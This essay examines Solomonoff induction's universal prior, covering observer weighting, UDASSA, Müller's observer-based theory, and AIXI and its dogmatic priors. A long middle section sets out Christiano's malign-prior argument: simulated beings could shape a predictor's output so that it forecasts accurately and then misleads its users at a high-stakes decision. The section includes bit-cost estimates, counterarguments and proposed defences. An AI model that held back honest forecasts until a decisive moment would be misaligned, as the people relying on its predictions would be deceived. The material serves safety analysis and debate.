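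Suppose the universe contains ten billion observers, and the read-out rule can reach each of them equally easily. Naming one takes log₂(10^10), or about 33 bits, so the program for any particular observer has a ten-billionth of the weight it would have if there were only one observer. If all ten billion have had exactly the same experiences so far, their programs all print the same data, and their weights add up to that full weight. If only one of them has your data, the other programs print something else, and your data gets only a ten-billionth of the full weight.

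This can affect which universe gets the most weight. Suppose the crowded universe's laws are 20 bits shorter than those of a universe with a single observer, and both predict your data equally well. The shorter laws multiply the crowded universe's weight by about a million, but locating you among its observers divides it by ten billion. The universe with one observer ends up with about 9,500 times as much weight.

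The 33 bits only cover the choice between observers. The rule must also specify what an observer is and which physical events in a brain count as data, neither of which appears in the laws of physics. A rule that prints the successive positions of some particle would probably be much shorter, so we might have expected our data to look like the history of a particle. Our data have already ruled out such rules, but the prior still predicted our data poorly.

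### Programs without a world

A program can also model the data directly, without simulating a universe. Suppose one such program is 400 bits long and its log loss is 0.01 bits higher per bit of data than that of the 1,000-bit program that simulates a universe. The direct program starts with 2^600 times as much weight. The two weights are equal after 60,000 bits of data, and after 100,000 bits the program with a universe has 2^400 times as much weight. But if the direct program predicts just as well, the ratio stays at 2^600 in its favor however much data arrives.

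The universal prior favours simulated worlds only if their better forecasts eventually make up for their extra length. There is some reason to expect this, because a lifetime of experience might have a short description as a small part of a universe with simple laws. Similarly, a very short formula generates the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape, and giving the formula and the coordinates of a region can take far fewer bits than describing the region directly.

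However, this only compares simulating a universe with writing out the data. A program could also simulate one person's surroundings in detail and use rough statistical rules for everything further away. It would save bits on the read-out rule, because its world is built around the person whose data it prints. But it would need extra bits for the statistical rules, and we can't calculate whether it would be shorter than a program that simulates the whole universe.

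### Applying the universal prior to who you are

In the late 1990s, Dai proposed using the universal prior to work out which observer you are likely to be, though he has since rejected the idea. His proposal became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". It applies the prior to *observer-moments*, stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Your probability of being a particular observer-moment is proportional to the weight of the programs that print it.

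Some supporters also believe that only mathematical objects exist and that all of them are equally real. The calculation does not require this belief, because someone who believes in a single physical universe can still use Solomonoff induction on their own data and ask which observer in that universe they are likely to be.

To get answers, supporters usually assume that the shortest programs for your data simulate a world and then extract the data from it. They also assume that the simulation and the extraction are separate parts of the program, so that we can hold one fixed while comparing lengths of the other. The 33-bit calculation used both assumptions.

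The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction guarantees only accurate forecasts, and a program can give those without containing anything that resembles our world. This weakens one argument for interpreting the hypotheses as simulated worlds, which is that we are observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth.

Separating the code for the laws from the code for the observer's location is even harder to justify. The code for the laws is a string of bits, which a program could also use as coordinates. "Read out whatever is at the place given by the code for the laws" is a short instruction, even if the coordinates are very long. An observer at that place would have far more weight than neighbouring observers, only because the program could reuse its own bits.

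Even granting both assumptions, the answers depend on the read-out rule. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person in room 0 if it lands heads, or two people with identical experiences in rooms 0 and 1 if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. If the rule uses one bit to name the room, three programs of equal length print your data, one for heads and two for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the rule instead picks an observer at random, heads and tails contribute equally and the probability is 1/2. Philosophers are split between the same two answers in a similar puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

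Suppose a longer row of rooms, numbered from 1 upwards, holds people with identical experiences, and the rule identifies a person by room number. Larger numbers generally take more bits because the code for a number must show where it ends. The table uses one standard code.

| Room numbers | Bits needed for each number | Weight of each room | Total weight of these rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
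| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The weights add up to 1 even if the row never ends, which would be impossible if infinitely many rooms had equal weights. The rooms after the millionth together have less than one 500,000th of the total weight, so adding infinitely many people to a row of a million would hardly affect how likely we think that world is. Theories that favour worlds with more people like you have trouble with such cases.

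But the person in room 1 gets 64 times the weight of the person in room 10, although they are equally real and have the same experiences. If there are only two rooms, the probabilities are 80% for room 1 and 20% for room 2. Suppose someone offers each person a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. Each expects to gain $10, so both accept, and together they always lose $40. Someone who cares only about their own winnings could still defend the bet, but a room number doesn't seem to be a good reason to expect to win.

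Supporters can reply that room numbers are only an illustration, and that the shortest real rule might treat people more evenly, though it cannot treat infinitely many people exactly evenly. But we do not know what the shortest rule is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulated mind and then splits into two computers, each one atom thick. He argued that UDASSA gives the mind the same total weight before and after the split, since a program can point to either layer even while they are joined. This works if the read-out rule picks out layers of atoms, but if it picks out whole computers, the split doubles the number of targets.

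The main weakness of UDASSA seems to be that we have no method for comparing candidates for the shortest read-out rule. This leaves plenty of room for people to pick whichever rule gives the answer they wanted. Ideal theories are often useful even though nobody can follow them exactly. For example, a doctor who roughly estimates how a test result affects the probability of a disease is doing a simplified version of the full Bayesian calculation. Guessing the shortest read-out rule is not a simplified calculation in the same way, because we can't compare the candidates.

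### Starting from observations alone

Markus Müller, the physicist who had tried and failed to find an objective way to choose a universal machine, proposes a theory that starts with an observer's state and doesn't assume a world. The state is a finite string of bits that includes everything the observer has stored, consciously or not. It grows by one bit at a time. If the state is now x, the chance that the next bit is 1 is the probability that Solomonoff's rescaled version of M assigns to a 1 after x.

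These forecasts are meant as real chances, which the observer need not believe or even know about. For example, an insect walking towards the edge of a table may have a high chance of falling even if it cannot hold beliefs about falling. Since there are many universal machines, the theory's predictions are only those that hold for all of them.

An apparent external world then follows from the convergence theorem. For any computable measure μ, the chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^-K(μ). This is because the set of infinite sequences on which M's forecasts converge to those of μ has probability 1 under μ, so by dominance it has probability at least 2^-K(μ) under M. Rescaling M can only increase this probability.

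Suppose μ describes what one person sees in a universe with simple laws. A program for μ can simulate the universe and then apply a rule that reads the observer's data out of the simulation. Müller calls this rule a "locator function", and *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) calls it a "computable pointer". If the observer's chances match those of μ, modelling the universe is a good way to predict what the observer will see next. The universe will also seem to the observer to have had a simple beginning, because a short program starts in a simple state and its state becomes more complicated as it runs. Müller compares this to the Big Bang.

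The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability that the observer will seem to live in a given universe. If the laws, initial state and locator together take 1,000 bits, the bound is 2^-1,000. Simpler universes have higher bounds. Müller does not know whether the chances must eventually match some computable measure. The theory also assumes that observers never forget anything, which he regards as a defect to fix in a later version.

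Müller then asks whether observers share a world. Suppose Alice seems to live in a simple universe where she meets Bob. Her universe gives probabilities for what will happen to the Bob she sees. The theory separately gives probabilities for what Bob will experience, based only on his own state. Alice may be nearly certain that she will see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise, but the probability that Bob will experience it could in principle be quite different.

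Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge if Bob's state in Alice's universe keeps growing and never loses any bits. Alice's universe assigns this convergence probability 1. The result is the earlier convergence theorem with Bob's part of that universe as the source.

The agreement can fail if Bob's state is too simple. Suppose his state has a complexity of 200 bits, while the laws of Alice's universe and the rule for finding Bob in it take 1,000. A program of little more than 200 bits can print Bob's state so far and then continue in some other way. This program has roughly 2^800 times the weight of the one that simulates Alice's universe and finds Bob. Bob's experiences may therefore have nothing to do with what Alice sees happen to him. Müller calls the Bob she sees a "probabilistic zombie". He argues for this bit count informally, without a proof, and thinks such cases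 are rare in everyday life.

The theory also offers an answer to a problem in cosmology. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations should occasionally produce a *Boltzmann brain*, a brain with false memories of a normal life. Müller imagines Bob living on a planet while 10^90 such brains happen to share his exact state. If Bob were equally likely to be the person on the planet or any one of the brains, he should expect his surroundings to dissolve into chaos. On Müller's theory, Bob is his state, and a possible future is more likely the more compressible it is as a continuation of that state. Ordinary life is a much more compressible continuation than sudden chaos, so Bob should expect ordinary life.

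Counting the length of the read-out rule also cancels the effect of the number of brains. Naming one of 10^90 equally accessible brains takes about 299 bits, so all 10^90 programs together have only as much weight as one program without those 299 bits. This alone does not make the chaotic future unlikely, because a rule for finding fluctuations might still be shorter than a rule for finding Bob on his planet.

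McQueen and Müller wrote their paper as a debate, with McQueen defending an external world. McQueen objects that the theory gives the chance that "you" will move from one state to another without making clear what you are, and argues that neither of two possible answers works. If selves exist in addition to the states, the theory has left out something fundamental. If a self is only a pattern of states, it is unclear what the chances belong to. Solomonoff induction as a theory of prediction avoids this problem because it assumes that somebody is receiving the data.

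### What programs can tell us about unobserved things

In the discussion of King's post, one commenter objected that Solomonoff induction can only predict observations and cannot describe reality. The instructions in a program mean things like "add 1 to register A" and do not refer to the world outside the machine. A person can suppose that the world is incomputable, but no program expresses that thought. If a program uses a pseudo-random number generator, nothing in the program shows whether the world is deterministic or the generator is just a convenient substitute for chance. Similarly, rounded numbers might represent a world with limited precision or approximate a world with unlimited precision.

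Someone replied that the language model GPT-4 can also output the sentence "suppose the world is non computable". The commenter answered that GPT-4 produces English sentences, while a Solomonoff predictor only runs programs. If that sentence appeared in the data, a program in the mixture could print it, but the program would get credit for predicting the words, whether or not they were true.

On the world reading, we might answer that a program describes a world if the steps of its calculation match the structure of events in that world. But we have to add this rule of interpretation, since M would be the same without it. The rule also doesn't cover incomputable worlds, because no program's steps can match them exactly.

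With such a rule, the world reading lets us draw conclusions about things we will never observe. Suppose one program simulates a universe with a galaxy so far away that it will never affect us. Another simulates the same universe but deletes the galaxy, which makes the program 30 bits longer. Both programs print the same data, so their relative weights never change. If the other programs in the mixture don't affect the comparison, we should be about a billion times more confident in the universe with the galaxy.

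This conclusion depends on the choice of machine. A different machine might have a very short instruction for deleting distant galaxies, which would reverse the odds. The two programs make identical forecasts, so more data cannot help, and neither can the usual reply that different machines eventually make similar forecasts. Anyone who claims that the galaxy probably exists therefore has to argue that the machine is a good guide to which worlds are likely.

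On the method reading, the two programs are the same forecasting method written in two ways. We can add their weights, and the question of the galaxy never comes up. A supporter of this reading can accept the commenter's objection completely, since a method does not have to describe anything. Both readings give forecasts about hidden things that we might observe later, such as a coin in a closed box. They differ about things that never affect the data.

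In Müller's view, the distant galaxy belongs to a universe that is useful for predicting observations but is not fundamental. Several equally short programs might generate the same observations through different calculations, and he sees no need for only one of them to be right. But his theory assigns probabilities directly to other people's experiences, even when nobody else can check the result.

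*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate him after his death. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a former physicist, says this is not a real question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world. Müller thinks it is a real question and that the patient's chance of waking up there depends on how well the simulated states continue his present one. Nobody else could test the answer, since the simulated person would remember falling asleep in the hospital either way.

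## Agents inside hypotheses who influence the predictions

So far we have assumed that nobody in a simulated universe tries to influence what the program prints. Paul Christiano dropped this assumption in a 2016 blog post. He argued that much of the universal prior's weight may belong to programs whose simulated inhabitants make them print our data in order to mislead us later. People who discuss the argument call such a prior *malign*.

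### How the argument works

The argument starts from the claim that a very short program can produce a universe with intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many neighbours are on. Its rules take only a few bytes but can produce very complicated patterns. Because M ignores running time, such a program can run for as long as evolution needs. Mark Xu, who sets out Christiano's argument and the objections to it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), adds that evolution is a fairly simple mathematical regularity and so probably occurs in many universes. Intelligent beings with goals would tend to control more and more of their universe.

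These beings could also control what the program prints. The program needs a read-out rule, and the beings could work out which rules are short by studying their own physics. In the Game of Life, "print the state of this cell every so many steps" is a short rule, especially for a cell that was on at the start. The beings could take over that cell and switch it on and off as they liked. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could choose its output by moving iron. This rule is too long to matter much, but the beings would look for shorter ones and could use many at once.

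Anyone who can influence M's forecasts can influence the people who act on them. Beings who care about other universes could therefore simulate many simple ones and look for people about to use M for an important decision. They would copy the data those people had given M and send it through the cell. Their program keeps its weight as long as the copy is accurate. When the decision comes, they can send whatever bits would lead those people to act as the beings want. In Xu's example, a person asks M which computer program to write and run next, and the beings could use the answer to bring themselves into that person's universe.

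The last premise is that programs like this could outweigh the straightforward program, which simulates our universe and reads our sensor. No predictor does better than M across all possible data, but the beings only need to do well where accuracy gives them influence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine on which the beings' own universe has a short description. By ignoring all the others, the beings can put a million to a billion times more weight on each universe they care about, a gain of 20 to 30 bits known as the *anthropic update*. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest gains them another ten bits.

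### Counting the bits

Xu also estimates how many bytes the beings' program needs. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and the shortest version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, a guess based on much simpler patterns, such as one with ten cells that grows forever. He allows another 2 bytes for a read-out rule that the beings can control. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.

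Xu compares this with the data we would give M before an important decision, which he puts at a megabyte or more. This comparison understates how many bits the beings need, because their program has to print the same megabyte. If they pick one of 1,024 data streams at random and ours is among them, that choice reduces their program's weight by ten bits, a factor of 1,024. We therefore need to compare the total number of bits each program needs to produce our data.

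The table does this with illustrative numbers of bits. The first two entries for the beings are Xu's estimates converted into bits, and the 700 and 300 bits for the straightforward program are what we assumed in the last section. We made up the rest.

| Cost in bits | Straightforward program | Program with influential beings |
|---|---|---|
| The beings' universe | none | 96 |
| A cell they can control | none | 16 |
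| Their decision to do this (one chance in 1,000) | none | 10 |
| Their guess about the read-out rule | none | 20 |
| Our universe | 700 | 700 |
| Our data within our universe | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 892 |

The beings' program uses 700 bits to specify our universe, because our universe is one of a vast number that they might target. But it needs far fewer bits than the straightforward program to locate our data, because the beings only consider data that people give to M before important decisions. The straightforward program has to distinguish our sensor from everything else in the universe. In this example, the beings' program is 108 bits shorter and so has 2^108 times the weight.

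The beings have the advantage as long as the first four rows total less than the 250 bits they save in the sixth. Here those rows total 142 bits. If they totaled 260, the straightforward program would have about 1,000 times the weight of the beings' program. Cole Wyeth makes much the same comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). He asks whether the physics of the beings' universe takes more bits to describe than our location does in ours, and says the answer isn't clear.

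A program could also make the same saving without any beings, by searching through universes for data that people give to M before important decisions and then printing those data. Nothing in such a program would be trying to mislead anyone. In an exchange with Christiano, one critic estimated that these search instructions take about 30 bits and that the route through the beings takes 81. The 81 bits consisted of 18 for the beings to arise, 18 for the program to print nothing until they are ready, 25 for them to guess the read-out rule correctly, 15 for them to decide to send such data and 5 for them to decide to mislead us eventually. On these figures, the harmless program has 2^51 times the weight of the harmful one.

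But the critic thought that another hour of work might move the estimate for the search instructions anywhere between 18 and 100 bits. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the beings' route took fewer bits, since they could deliberately create something easier to find than "an important decision". Neither could calculate the lengths. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that the debate lacks even rough counts of how many short programs contain such beings and how many contain people who use the universal prior.

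### Whether the beings could know what to print

The inhabitants of a simulated universe have no evidence of what the program running it prints. For any program that prints 1 when a cell is on, an equally short program prints 0 instead, and the inhabitants of both see exactly the same things. Christiano's critic concluded that the inhabitants could control the output only by luck.

Christiano answered that the beings don't need to know the rule a program uses to read them, because some program will happen to use the one they expect. Suppose they switch a cell on for each 1 in our data and off for each 0. The program with the reversed rule prints the opposite of our data and is ruled out at the first bit, while the program with the expected rule prints the data correctly. Not knowing the rule therefore reduces the beings' weight by one bit but leaves their message intact in the remaining program.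 The people who built our sensor didn't know how a program might read it either, and they never considered the problem. Beings who try to be easy to read, and who use many places at once, should be more successful.

The critic also argued that the beings would have good reason to do nothing. If their program has matched our data so far, carrying on as before is the safest way to keep matching it, and misleading us might end their simulation. Christiano replied that nobody has to be running the program. The program's weight depends on its length and output, and its inhabitants lose nothing when a wrong bit removes it from M's forecasts. But his reply makes their motive less direct, because they would have to act on the belief that people elsewhere might be reasoning about what beings like them do. Christiano accepts that his argument fails if no beings think this way.

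Timing might also be a problem, because the shortest read-out rules start at the first step of the simulation, long before any life exists. Xu reports Christiano's answer that a rule for our own data must also start late, so this does not put the beings at a special disadvantage. Some large numbers also have short descriptions, so the instruction "start at step N" can be short even when N is large. Other rules might read a cell too often for any machine to control it, but the beings could calculate the bits in advance and send them quickly, or use a slower rule.

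They also have to know which universal machine we use. Christiano imagines them simulating an astronomical number of civilisations to learn which machines are popular. Xu suggests that we could defend ourselves by letting precise historical data, such as the past year's lottery results, determine our machine. Beings who could not simulate our history that precisely would lose the anthropic update. This may not stop beings with enough computing power, or groups of them that coordinate.

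If many groups of beings want different things, their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, the beings in each could act with a probability of 1%. That would reduce each group's weight by about seven bits, but a group that did act would face only about one rival on average, instead of 99.

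Xu points out that a program can predict well and then mislead us without containing an instruction to start misleading us at a certain bit, because the beings inside it work out the plan for themselves. Such a program therefore need not be longer than one that only predicts well.

### Whether they could afford the computation

No program can calculate M, so beings in a computable universe can't calculate it either. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the beings would have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it with much less computing power than its users need. Someone replied that such gaps in computing power are common, since methods of solving the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. For instance, we can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner without calculating any of its moves.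 But a general prediction of this kind isn't enough for the beings, who have to reproduce our data exactly and recognise the important decision when it comes.

Xu accepts that this might not be worth the computing power, which the beings could use for things they value in their own universe. Small historical details might also affect how people use the prior. But much of the computing power needed doesn't depend on how many universes the beings hope to influence, and some universes may have far more computing power than others.

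The comparison changes if we approximate M by limiting how long programs may run. In the beings' program, life has to evolve and the inhabitants have to simulate other universes before the program prints anything useful. A strict time limit would exclude this program, and probably a full simulation of our own universe too, so the predictor would have to rely on faster methods. Xu thinks the argument may not matter in practice because M is so hard to compute.

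A reviewer of Xu's post disagreed, arguing that a predictor can be vulnerable without running any of these simulations if it prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about what beings in other universes would probably do. Such a predictor could conclude that it is in a simulation by following an argument, as a person might. A commenter doubted that anyone should be 95% confident in a conclusion reached this way. The reviewer replied that people might be that confident if the theory also explained a measured physical constant that nothing else could explain.

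### Rebuilding our world

In another version of the argument, the beings recreate our surroundings instead of sending bits through a cell. Wyeth calls their universe Adversaria and ours Predictoria. He quotes Dai, who supposes that both universes have the same laws and that Adversaria's inhabitants build a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that intervene at crucial moments. A program that outputs the data of someone in the real Predictoria specifies the laws, an initial state and the person's location. For someone in a copy, the program specifies the same laws, Adversaria's initial state and a location in Adversaria. Dai argues that the two programs have about the same length, so the trillion copies together get far more weight than the original.

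Wyeth denies that a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. Specifying one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which can cancel the effect of having so many copies, as with the Boltzmann brains. The effect is not canceled if the read-out rule specifies locations directly and every location takes the same number of bits.

The program for a copy must also specify when the beings intervene. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, so moments that are easy to describe become rarer as time passes. Wyeth concludes that people who never see an intervention should eventually decide that none is coming, but that this could take many years, and their worry might return around important moments. Dai suggests that the beings could delay that decision further by stopping each copy soon after its intervention and reusing the computing power for a new copy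 that starts from an untouched history and has a later intervention.

Wyeth used to reject the whole argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. He still guesses the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. For the argument to work, the beings' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care a lot about what happens in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with beings in similar universes whom they cannot fully simulate.

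### Worlds or forecasters

On the world reading, the argument is about which world we are in. If the beings' program has most of the weight, we should believe that beings in another universe probably control our data, and calling the result an attack seems odd. Wyeth used to think this way, reasoning that if Solomonoff induction gives the possibility significant weight, we should take it seriously too.

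He changed his mind because M leaves out something we know. Anyone who predicts events in our universe is part of it, so we should not be surprised that our data come from a sensor connected to a predictor. M does not favor such data over a record of conditions inside a star or a cloud of dust. This is why the straightforward program in the table needs 300 bits to locate our data, and the beings gain their advantage by using fewer. A supporter of the world reading can therefore reply that M's weights are not the right degrees of belief, and that a prior that took our situation into account would give the beings less weight.

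On the method reading, the argument is about forecasters with aims of their own, and we needn't believe that the beings exist anywhere. The pool contains methods that produce forecasts by simulating such beings, and these methods gain weight in the same way as any other. A method that will forecast honestly forever and one that will mislead us at the millionth bit can have the same record until then. Similarly, we can't infer from a financial adviser's years of good advice whether he will still advise us well once he can earn a commission by recommending a particular fund.

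The weights are the same whether we read the programs as possible worlds or as prediction methods. Suppose the beings' program has 99% of the weight and gives a 100% probability that the next bit is 1. M then gives at least a 99% probability that the next bit is 1. Someone who reads the program as a method may deny that the beings' universe exists and still act on a forecast that the simulated beings chose.

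We have to change the prior to get a different forecast, for example by choosing another machine or limiting running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a better decision theory could help, because the beings would gain nothing from an agent that refused to respond to them. Another commenter replied that the agent would see the beings' influence only as its own beliefs about the world, which it needs to make any decision.

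### What the regret bound allows

The regret bound limits the total damage, but it doesn't prevent a single disastrous forecast. Suppose a trustworthy predictor has 2^-20 of the current weight, or about one millionth, and the beings' program has the rest. The trustworthy predictor's weight can double at most 20 times before it reaches 1, so from now on M's total log loss can exceed that predictor's by at most 20 bits. Over the next million bits of data, the excess averages at most 0.00002 bits per bit of data.

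M might lose the 20 bits gradually, for example 0.1 bits on each of 200 unimportant forecasts, but it can also lose them all at once. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who give a predictor data from a sensor and ask it for the next bits, which a person will provide after thinking in a sealed room for a year. They can then use that person's conclusions without waiting a year.

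Suppose the next bit will be 1 if the person concludes that a new technology is safe and 0 otherwise, and the person will in fact conclude that it is dangerous. The trustworthy predictor assigns 0 a probability of 100%, and the beings' program assigns it 0%. M then assigns it a probability of 2^-20, which leaves 99.9999% for "safe". When the 0 arrives a year later, all the weight shifts to the trustworthy predictor. M has lost exactly 20 bits more than the trustworthy predictor, as the bound permits, and the two make the same forecasts from then on. But by then people may have been using the technology for a year.

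With the 108-bit advantage from the table, the beings could do this five times. Each time, they would give the true bit a probability of 2^-20 instead of zero, so their program would lose 20 bits of its advantage but stay in the mixture. After the fifth time, it would still be eight bits ahead.

A reviewer of Xu's post argued that we can solve the problem by giving M enough data before we ask it for anything. In any computable world, M eventually predicts as well as the best program, so the beings can mislead us only a limited number of times before they lose their influence. But as long as their program and the trustworthy predictor give our data the same probabilities, more data doesn't change the programs' relative weights, so the beings can wait to mislead us until we ask M for something.

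Someone replied to the reviewer that we may never get feedback on some important decisions. If the sealed room stays closed, the true bit never enters the data, so the beings' program keeps its full weight even though its prediction misled us. The regret bound doesn't count this mistake, because it only covers bits that eventually enter the data.

For a single decision, the probability M gives to the actual outcome is at least the trustworthy predictor's probability for it multiplied by that predictor's share of the weight. If the trustworthy predictor had half the weight, M would give the 0 in the example a probability of at least 50%, and people would know that the technology might be dangerous. If its share were one millionth, the guaranteed minimum would be only one in a million, which is almost useless. We have no way to calculate which of these situations we are in.

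## Choosing actions with the prior

So far M has only supplied forecasts, and people have decided what to do with them. If an agent uses a universal prior to choose its own actions, its data depend on what it does. It also needs forecasts for actions it may never take, so it may never find out whether those forecasts were right.

### AIXI

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. On each turn k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and its environment returns a *percept* eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m turns.

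Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models both sides as Turing machines, each of which reads what the other writes. An environment is then a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. It has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept depends on later actions. Each program has the weight 2^-ℓ(q), which gives a series of percepts the probability

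ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^-ℓ(q), where the sum runs over all programs q that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ.

On turn k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} max{aₖ₊₁} Σ{eₖ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The braces show what each sum or maximum ranges over, and everything before turn k is fixed at what happened. The sums average over the percepts that might come, and the maxima pick the best response to each. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that the sums and maxima have to alternate in the order of events. Suppose a light will show which of two boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent then opens one box. If the agent had to choose before the light came on, it could expect only 1/2. The formula gives 1 because the choice of box comes after the sum over what the light might show.

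As with M, we can divide this mixture into hypotheses in more than one way. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that a weighted sum over probabilistic environments gives the same mixture up to a constant factor. In either version, each hypothesis has to specify what happens under every sequence of actions, while a hypothesis in M only has to give probabilities for one stream of data.

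We might try to avoid this by applying M to a single record in which actions and percepts alternate, then dividing M's values to forecast the percept after any action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the two priors separately. It notes that every semimeasure over such records yields an environment, but that the converse seems to fail if both must be lower semicomputable. In any case, the forecasts we get by division also concern actions the agent may never take.

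### What the data cannot show

Suppose an agent has 100 turns and two possible actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 each turn until the agent first takes action B. From that turn on, whatever the agent does, it gets a reward of 1 every turn in one environment and 0 in the other. The agent gives the first environment a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6.

If the agent always takes A, it collects 50. If it starts with B, it expects 0.4 × 100 = 40, and waiting before it takes B doesn't help. It therefore takes A on every turn. Both environments assign a probability of 100% to each percept that follows A, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

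A second agent with the weights reversed expects 60 from B and takes it immediately. Before that first action, neither agent has made a mistake, and if both had taken A throughout, their forecasts would have been identical and perfect. The regret bound would hold for both, with zero regret, and we could not tell from it which of them was right about B.

The problem depends on the loss being permanent. If the agent can return to A after a bad result with B, trying B first is worth 100 in the good environment and 99 × 0.5 = 49.5 in the bad one, or 69.7 on average. Even if the good environment had a weight of only 2%, trying B would be worth slightly more than 50. An agent that maximises expected reward explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than exploring loses.

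Hutter uses an even simpler example with two environments. In each, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to 0 forever, but the actions are swapped between the two environments. No agent can do well in both. This problem doesn't arise in sequence prediction, because a wrong forecast doesn't change the sequence.

Actions can also make learning much slower. Suppose a safe has a 20-bit code. If the bits of the code arrive one at a time as data, an even mixture of all possible codes assigns each bit a probability of one half, and its total loss is 20. But an agent that tries whole codes learns from each failure only that one code is wrong, so it may need more than a million attempts. Hutter gives a general version of this example and concludes that no useful bound on an agent's mistakes can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

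Hutter also explains why the convergence theorem doesn't carry over. The mixture's forecasts still converge to the true probabilities for the actions the agent takes, and the proof treats those actions as "pure spectators". But to choose well, the agent also has to forecast correctly what would follow its other actions. In some environments, forecasts for the actions taken and not taken are guaranteed to improve together, but he notes that this isn't true of some relevant environments.

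### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of universal machine can determine everything AIXI does. In 2003, Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal and said that it depended only slightly on this choice.

Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy π we like. (A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history.) They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

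ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, for some small ε.

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment keeps a positive weight. ν and ξ give every percept the same probability as long as the agent follows π, so their shares of the weight never change. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the weight and ξ about 1%.

Leike and Hutter scale the value of a policy so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If it continues with π, it can expect whatever ξ predicts for π. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as that value is above 0.01. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior follows π and earns about 1/3 per turn, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing at random. (The threat fails if the agent cares only about the next reward.)

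By the usual standard, the machine behind this prior isn't far from an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, the ordinary machine's programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the new machine. For sequence prediction, that difference would add about seven to the regret bound. Here the two priors make exactly the same forecasts while the agent follows π. Yet an agent using the ordinary prior may leave π immediately, and an agent using the new one never will.

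Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of m turns. With two actions, every program starts with m extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action on each turn where the extra bit is 1. Coin tosses supply these bits, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent chose, and all policies are equally good. This machine is stranger than the first one because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

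These priors undermine the main arguments for calling AIXI optimal. One argument uses a policy's *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, which is its expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. But if we build AIXI with one machine and measure its score with another, the score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. If we measure with a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

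Another argument is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever a rival departs from a policy, some environment rewards the policy forever from that point and gives the rival nothing. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

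One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Leike and Hutter discuss another agent whose average performance approaches the best possible regardless of the machine, but it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. In the example with A and B, an agent that is certain to explore will eventually take B and lose everything if the environment is the bad one.

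### Why this favours the world reading

On the world reading, the weight of 0.4 is the agent's degree of belief that B leads to the large reward. The agent can have this belief without having tried B, because a world determines what would happen after B as well as what happens after A. Experience with other actions can also support the belief. For example, people who have never stepped off a cliff have dropped stones, and simple accounts of falling stones also apply to falling people.

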